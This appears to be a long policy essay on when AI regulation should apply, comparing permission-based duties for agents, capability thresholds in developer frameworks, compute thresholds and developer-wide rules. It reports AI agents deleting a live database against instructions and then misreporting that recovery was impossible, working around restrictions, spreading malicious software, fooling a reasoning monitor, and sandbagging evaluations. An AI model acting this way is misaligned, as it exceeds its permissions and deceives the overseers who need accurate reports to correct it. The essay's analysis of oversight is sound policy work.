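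Sometimes the person watching an agent is also the one it harms, but notices too late to prevent the loss. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He wrote on X that the agent had deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, which turned out to be false.

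Lemkin saw everything the agent wrote. He had chosen the tool and knew it was an AI, so a label or disclosure would have added nothing. A limit on what the agent could delete would have helped. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate the database that developers experiment on from the one their customers use.

### A trigger based on permissions

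A process trigger for agents could start with what their software lets them do.

| Permission | Example | Can somebody undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open a supplier's price list | Usually nothing to undo, unless private data leaks |
| Write | Change or delete a customer's record | Yes, with a recent backup |
| Send | Email a landlord or submit a police form | Rarely |
| Spend | Buy a flight | Sometimes, through a refund |
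| Use passwords | Log in as an employee | Depends on what the account can do |

Duties could begin when an agent can do any of these things without a person approving the particular action:

- send messages or forms to outsiders, or spend money
- use a password, or anything that works like one, on somebody else's system
- change or delete data that its operator has no tested way of restoring

The last condition includes the word "tested" because of Lemkin's experience. His backup worked, but when the agent deleted the database, he had only the agent's word on whether it would.

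The trigger would also have to depend on what the agent can do rather than on its instructions. In Philadelphia, Anthropic told the agent not to log in or buy things, but the browser could presumably still do both. In the four break-ins, the testers thought the agents had no internet access, so a trigger based on the testers' intentions would not have applied to any of those tests. An operator would therefore need to check what an agent can reach before starting it, which is little work compared with the 10 to 34 hours that each of those runs lasted.

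This makes the rule broad, because almost any agent with an ordinary web browser can submit a form. It would meet the first condition even if its owner only wanted it to look up train times. Software can block form submissions, and operators who want to avoid the duties would have good reason to use that block. But some websites act on a request as soon as someone opens a link, and Claude's use of link shorteners shows that an agent may get around the limits of a reading tool. "Read-only" is safest when the agent works on a copy of the data and has no connection to anything else.

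### One agent with two sets of permissions

A restaurant chain might use the same model as an agent in two ways. In the first year, the agent reads a daily copy of the stock records and suppliers' price lists and drafts an order, which an employee checks and places. In the second year, the chain lets the agent log in to the suppliers' ordering systems, place orders, email suppliers about problems and pay invoices.

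If the agent misreads a figure in the first year and decides to buy 1,000 kg of tomatoes instead of 100, the employee will probably notice. If it makes the same mistake in the second year, the supplier delivers the full order, and either the chain pays for 900 kg it can't use or the supplier takes the excess back at a loss.

A capability trigger treats the two years alike, because the model hasn't changed. A release trigger does too, since the chain had access from the start. A permission trigger would apply only in the second year, with duties like these:

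| Duty | Read-only agent | Agent with full access |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | None for the agent, since an employee places the order | A person approves unusual orders, deletions and large payments |
| Logs | Which records it opened | Every action and the account it used |
| Notice to outsiders | None | Suppliers know which messages and logins belong to the agent, and whom to call |
| Incident reports | Only if private data leaks | The chain tells any supplier the agent has harmed, and reports serious cases to a regulator |

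Approval doesn't have to take much time. If the agent places 60 orders a day and only three exceed the chain's limit of €2,000, an employee reviews three orders. The limit should apply to the day's total for each supplier as well as to single orders, because an agent that can't place an order for €3,000 might place two for €1,500. Anthropic found that most of the cases in its October report followed this pattern, which it calls "persistence". When Claude couldn't complete a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

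The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. A year would be a better minimum for agents with full access. The earliest of Anthropic's four break-ins happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August. An organisation that deleted its logs after six months might have had nothing left to search by then.

Notice would help suppliers protect themselves. A supplier that knows which login belongs to an agent can set its own limits, such as refusing any order ten times larger than usual until it has phoned the chain. It can also trace a strange order to the right company. Philadelphia's police could not have traced their tip, since Claude left no name or contact details.

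Unauthorised access or a loss to an outsider would be a more useful threshold for incident reports than SB 53's mass casualties. The chain would tell the supplier about the tomatoes but wouldn't need to tell a regulator. If the agent used an employee's password to open another customer's account, the chain would report it to both the supplier and the regulator, even if nobody lost money.

### Singapore's framework and US standards

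Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority took a similar approach in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, issued in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to consider, before they deploy an agent, whether it can only read data or also change it, whether it can reach outside systems, and how easily someone could reverse what it does. It also advises them to give the agent only the tools and data it needs, and to decide at which points a person must approve its actions. Its examples of irreversible actions include permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments.

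Under these criteria, Anthropic's web test would have needed a narrower tool or a person to approve each form, and Lemkin's agent would have had to ask before deleting anything. But the framework is voluntary and written for organisations that deploy agents. It does not give a supplier or a police department any right to be told about a mistake.

US work has so far concentrated on technical standards. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Its cybersecurity centre also asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and control what they have permission to do. A permission rule would need this work, though it sounds narrower than Singapore's framework. If an agent uses an employee's own login, neither the employer nor the supplier can tell from its logs whether the agent or the employee placed an order.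 A separate identity for the agent would also let the employer cancel its access without locking out the employee.

NIST's standards are normally voluntary for private companies too, though customers and insurers can make them a condition of doing business. AI developers can do the same in their contracts. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. These requirements depend on how the partner configures the model and apply before any customer has access.

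In Europe, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice can require a developer to update its report on a model after giving the model new tools. The restaurant chain isn't a developer, so the Code would not require the chain to do anything when it gave its agent the passwords.

### Objections to permission rules

An agent's permissions change far more often than its model does. An employee may give an agent access to a calendar and a password, then revoke both the same day. If each change required a new assessment, people would stop using agents for small jobs or use them without telling anyone.

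Duties should attach to a few broad levels of access. Giving an agent its first payment card would change its level, but connecting a second email account wouldn't if it could already send email. Software can record such changes automatically, so an operator wouldn't have to file anything. This works less well when an agent finds access that nobody gave it, as when Mythos 5 used login details from one of the systems that had installed its malicious software. In such cases, the operator needs to monitor what the agent does as well as keep a list of what it may do.

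The objection about approvals is more serious, because a person who approves 200 harmless actions in a day will probably approve the next one without reading it. An approver may also rely on the agent's own explanation, which can be wrong in the cases that matter. Anthropic found this problem with an automated monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring.

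An approval request should therefore show facts taken from the software, such as the recipient, the amount and the number of records that would be deleted, and leave out the agent's argument for going ahead. Companies can also use automatic blocks for most actions and reserve human review for the rest. One block that Anthropic describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* stops the action, ends the task and alerts a human when it detects that a model is trying to escape a test or has unexpectedly obtained internet access. Automatic blocks also make mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, the filter that screens autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two of the three main break-ins, while the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three.

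The company ran those tests on its own tools. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a lab that works on AI oversight, welcomed Anthropic's October disclosure but said it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification", according to Bot Mutiny. An independent tester could check the blocks on a small set of known incidents without reading the company's private records.

It is also hard to say who should have the duties. If they fall on the person who grants the permissions, then with a personal agent that would be someone paying $20 a month, who can't keep proper logs or judge whether a block works. Placing every duty on the developer would ignore decisions that others make. In the UK case, Anthropic had built the model, but a government institute had chosen to connect it to the internet. In the four earlier break-ins, an outside partner had built the faulty exercises.

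A sensible rule would assign duties according to what each party controls. The company that supplies an agent would provide logs, spending limits and approval requests, with the safer settings switched on by default. A business that changes those settings, as the restaurant chain did, would become responsible for checking orders and telling suppliers about mistakes. Private users would have no duties beyond the ordinary law, but they could still be held legally responsible if their agent sends an abusive email.

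This division would leave some gaps. A hobbyist who downloads an open model and connects it to her own email has no supplier to set limits, and a small shop may turn off approval requests because they are annoying. Default settings would still protect many people who never think about permissions. Once Replit separates a customer's test database from the live one, the customer doesn't have to understand the risk or remember to give the agent the right instruction.

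## Claude Mythos and duties set by capability

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it restricted access because of how well the model could hack. Ordinary customers could not use it, but a programme called Project Glasswing gave access to Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Microsoft and other organisations so that they could test their own products before criminals had a similar model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). The software developer Willison (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

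### How large the jump was

Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos's hacking abilities, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on several hacking tests and its launch caused no disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews all the public evidence Epoch could find. It treats finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit, the code that uses a flaw to break in, as separate abilities.

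The jump in exploit capability was real. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a clear improvement over earlier models. Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulated attacks in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

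The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so these organisations may have searched much harder than before. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mostly improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

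A regulator basing a rule on this case would therefore have to specify which hacking ability the rule covers. A threshold for writing exploits would have separated Mythos Preview from its predecessors, but a threshold for finding flaws might not have.

### What Anthropic could still do with it

Project Glasswing determined which outsiders got Claude Mythos Preview. Neither it nor any law stopped Anthropic from using the model internally. If training the model took enough compute to fall under California's SB 53, Anthropic had to follow its own safety framework and give the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, but it didn't need anyone's permission to use the model.

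Restricting outsiders but not staff makes sense if the main danger is misuse by criminals, since a company can vet its employees. It offers much less protection against a model that causes harm without being asked to, as Mythos 5 did when it published malicious software during a test.

### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

A capability trigger needs a named ability, a threshold, a test and a safeguard tied to the result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has all four. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It chose abilities that tests can measure and that could plausibly lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

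Each ability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in hacking if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in hacking for the first time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this coding model passed the levels OpenAI had set on three tests: hacking puzzles, attacks on web applications, and break-ins to simulated networks. It solved 12 of the 15 network scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but it applied the safeguards against misuse because it couldn't rule that out.

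OpenAI makes each of these decisions internally. A group of its leaders reviews the results and recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

### Before internal use or only before release

OpenAI's thresholds bring different duties at different stages. Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions.

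| Threshold | During development | Before large-scale internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, biology and chemistry | Security controls | Nothing further listed | Safeguards against misuse |
| High, hacking | Security controls | Safeguards against misalignment | Safeguards against misuse |
| High, AI self-improvement | Security controls | Nothing further listed | Nothing further listed |
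| Critical, any ability | Halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The same | The same |

In the self-improvement row, the High level surprisingly requires only security controls, which mostly protect the model from theft. But a model that speeds up AI research does so mainly inside the organization that developed it.

Google DeepMind made nearly the opposite choice in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It generally reviews the case for a model's safety before an external launch, but it extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

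Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, puts more weight on reporting. It includes a roadmap of safety goals and sets rules for "Risk Reports", including how Anthropic selects outside reviewers and what access they get. It now covers the older system of AI Safety Levels only in an appendix of notes. A Risk Report can describe the dangers of internal use, but it doesn't make employees wait until a safeguard is ready.

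All three companies can rewrite these documents. Anthropic issued version 3.1 on 2 April 2026, partly because readers had noticed unclear wording, and was on version 3.4 by July.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the accusation as a possible first test of SB 53.

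The dispute concerns the table entry for High hacking ability. In the safeguards column, the framework requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and adds no further condition. The neighbouring column, which describes the risk, mentions models that could get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

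OpenAI called the wording ambiguous. It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models with both abilities, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The critics' reading is better, though OpenAI's isn't absurd. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary from before the dispute, interprets the clause as the critics do but adds "probably". The framework also lists a lack of autonomous ability among the claims OpenAI can make in a report on its safeguards against a misaligned model. If OpenAI is supposed to argue this point in the report, it can hardly be a reason not to write one. In OpenAI's favor, the framework's entry on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report when a model has High ability in any tracked area. This requirement would be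 partly redundant if every model with High hacking ability needed the report anyway.

OpenAI also had trouble showing that the model lacked autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks for tens of hours, but the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

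OpenAI used different standards of proof for hacking and autonomy. It treated the model as High in hacking because it couldn't rule that level out, but as lacking autonomy even though its tests were too weak to rule autonomy out. Applying the first standard to both abilities would have triggered the safeguards on either reading of the clause. OpenAI didn't have all the safeguards ready. It monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not have been adequate.

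The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. After the break-in at Hugging Face, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly put the same safeguards in place, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that SB 53 demands little, since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. In this case the company also interpreted the plan, and it published its interpretation on the same day as the model's test results.

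### Astra and the pause in training

OpenAI restricted some internal work in August because of a capability finding. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal activities with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and tests.

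OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. OpenAI gives both the Hugging Face break-in and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down, so it is impossible to tell how much the capability threshold would have achieved alone.

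According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded by 1 September that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It had restarted the large run four days earlier. One of its new tests gave models nearly impossible hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that customers' versions have, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. A threshold based on ability alone doesn't account for the fact that the more capable model can be the better behaved one.

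Whether OpenAI followed its framework is again debatable. The 2025 text requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. OpenAI could argue that those controls were the missing standard, but a critic could answer that a company shouldn't write the standard while it is already training the model the standard applies to.

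Later in the year OpenAI moved towards duties that don't depend on a test result. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would be a process trigger. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

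### Tests can understate ability

OpenAI regards any single round of tests as a "lower bound" on what a model can do, because people may later find better tools or methods for getting results out of it. A dangerous model can also score too low for several other reasons.

Safety training can make a model refuse a question it could have answered. To allow for this, OpenAI tests versions that rarely refuse, and in its biology tests it counts refusals as correct answers. A model can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about subjects such as biology, and that its reasoning sometimes referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

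Some tests are too easy, and on others a perfect score is impossible. Models scored close to the maximum on several of the tests that people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, which hid the gap between the two. On ExploitGym, Epoch AI assumes that only about 65% of the tasks are possible. If so, a model that solves 60% of the tasks has solved about 92% of the possible ones, but a regulator who saw only the raw score might think the model mediocre.

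Test results also go out of date when a company keeps training the model, even if the test was perfect. Some published results for Mythos Preview came from an early version that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, but Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger version.

Scores can also be too high. Astra got 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so the company built a second test from 20 newer ones.

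The best response to this uncertainty is the one OpenAI used for hacking, which was to apply safeguards once it could no longer rule out that a model had the ability. Some models will get safeguards they don't need, but with hacking this does relatively little harm, because the models are also useful for defence and the company can still give them to vetted users.

### Training compute as a stand-in

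Laws mostly don't use these tests to set which models they cover. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and SB 53's threshold is 10^26. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes compute as fairly easy to define and check, and as a good guide to ability among models of the same type.

The link between compute and ability weakens when developers change their methods. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, while many people had expected a model far larger than GPT-4. o1 beat other frontier models at mathematics and coding. Its smaller version, o1-mini, also outperformed many frontier models in those fields and almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A few months later another small model, o3-mini,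 matched the full-size o1.

Models like these also do better with more inference compute, which a training threshold ignores. Processing one token takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters that works through 50 million tokens on a hard problem uses about:

2 × (100 billion parameters) × (50 million tokens) = 10^19 FLOP

CAISI's testers found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still producing new results after that many tokens. But 10^19 FLOP is only a millionth of the AI Act's threshold, so adding the inference compute for a single task would barely change the legal total, even if the extra compute determined whether an attack succeeded.

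A distilled model, trained to imitate a larger one, can also stay below the threshold. Lawmakers could count the compute that produced the larger model's answers, but then they would need rules for many similar cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design and the developer uses it to train a new model below the threshold. They also ask whether failed training runs count. Two states could answer these questions differently, so the same model could be a frontier model in one state but not the other.

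Training compute also doesn't measure what a model is permitted to do. One of Anthropic's small models sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and it needed only a browser to do so. A hundred small models working together can be more dangerous than one large model, even though each took little compute to train.

Compute thresholds also become too broad as computing gets cheaper and ordinary models pass them. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can change the AI Act's thresholds itself, whereas SB 53 only requires a yearly reassessment. It wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it over time. Such a definition would track the danger more closely, but the problems with capability tests would then affect which models are covered.

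Compute works best as a first filter. A developer whose model will exceed a compute threshold knows early that it will have to test the model, and the test results can then determine which safeguards the model needs. The filter will likely miss some dangerous models, so legislators shouldn't treat a model below the threshold as safe.

### Government access before release

The US government became involved in decisions about particular models in June 2026, when an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give it access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that a licensing system resulted anyway.

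Developers will probably find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request, mainly because of what happened to Anthropic. On 9 June it launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use that passed some requests to a weaker model. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers didn't get them back until 1 July.

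| Measure | How it selects models | When it applies | Does it cover a model that never leaves its developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Hacking ability | When Anthropic offers access | No |
| Voluntary framework | Being among the most advanced | Up to 30 days before release | Probably not, since there is no release date |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | Apparently capability | After release | No |
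| OpenAI's controls on Astra | Hacking ability | Once OpenAI can't rule out Critical ability | Yes |

The federal measures select models by capability, but they time officials' access by the release date. If a company's staff started using a model in February and the company released it in September, officials with 30 days' access before release would first see it in August. They might find a dangerous ability in time to protect the public from criminals, but too late to affect what the model had already done for its developer.

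US export controls can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, so a strict order might even limit which employees could work on a model. But it would restrict them by nationality, and an American engineer could still give the model too many permissions.

The arrangement is also hard to assess from outside. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so developers and the public can't compare the government's threshold with those the companies have published.

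### Regulating the developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make fewer duties depend on the properties of any one model. Their $1 billion threshold would count only spending on broadly capable AI models, either in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers.

They compare AI companies with banks rather than drug manufacturers. A medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each product. A bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail, which is why financial regulators supervise the whole company. An AI model's safety similarly depends on its developer's monitoring, security and staff.

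Some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models can also be dangerous only when combined, such as a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows about them.

Such a rule also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. The developer would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the models it was training, storing or using. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase its models' abilities or the risk of severe harm. Letting a model start training runs on the main cluster might well qualify, and the developer couldn't avoid the duty by arguing that the model itself hadn't changed.

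For internal use, a spending threshold works better than a revenue threshold like SB 53's. Under SB 53, a company that spends $3 billion of investors' money on a model and sells nothing would not have to send California summaries of internal risks, although it might be the developer whose internal use matters most. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would cover that company.

The White House is considering a related idea, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. According to Lawfare, critics fear that the industry would control such a body or that its rules would be stifling. Defenders propose that a government agency supervise it, and that companies be able to appeal its decisions to that agency and then to a federal court.

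One objection to entity-based rules is that a company's size doesn't show which of its activities are dangerous. Such rules would certainly have covered OpenAI in July 2026, but that alone would not have fixed its sandbox. Some other condition still has to determine when a developer must isolate a test or get a person's approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, and would keep some rules about models and uses within the wider regime.

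The burden depends on the duties lawmakers impose, which could range from simple disclosure to the permanent inspections that nuclear plants face. A high threshold exempts start-ups, but it also gives a company that spends $950 million a reason to stay below the threshold or move some of its research into a separate firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with the second tactic, since banking and employment law already have ways of treating connected companies as one. Such a move would also be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier.

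Small developers with dangerous models are a more serious problem. Suppose 30 people take a freely available model, spend $5 million training it further on hacking, and sell it to anyone who pays. They would be far below the spending threshold. This may be possible soon. Epoch AI cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Building a working attack is much harder than recognising a flaw, but small models could become able to do that too.

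Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be enough if such abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer. Strict limits on owning and using capable models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They favour investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models, which is roughly what Project Glasswing tried to do for software.

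They also accept that a law could cover any developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous abilities, if legislators draft it cautiously. Such a law would cover the 30-person company if somebody tested its model. The company would have little reason to test the model itself, so a public body such as CAISI would need the authority and staff to test models from developers below every size threshold.
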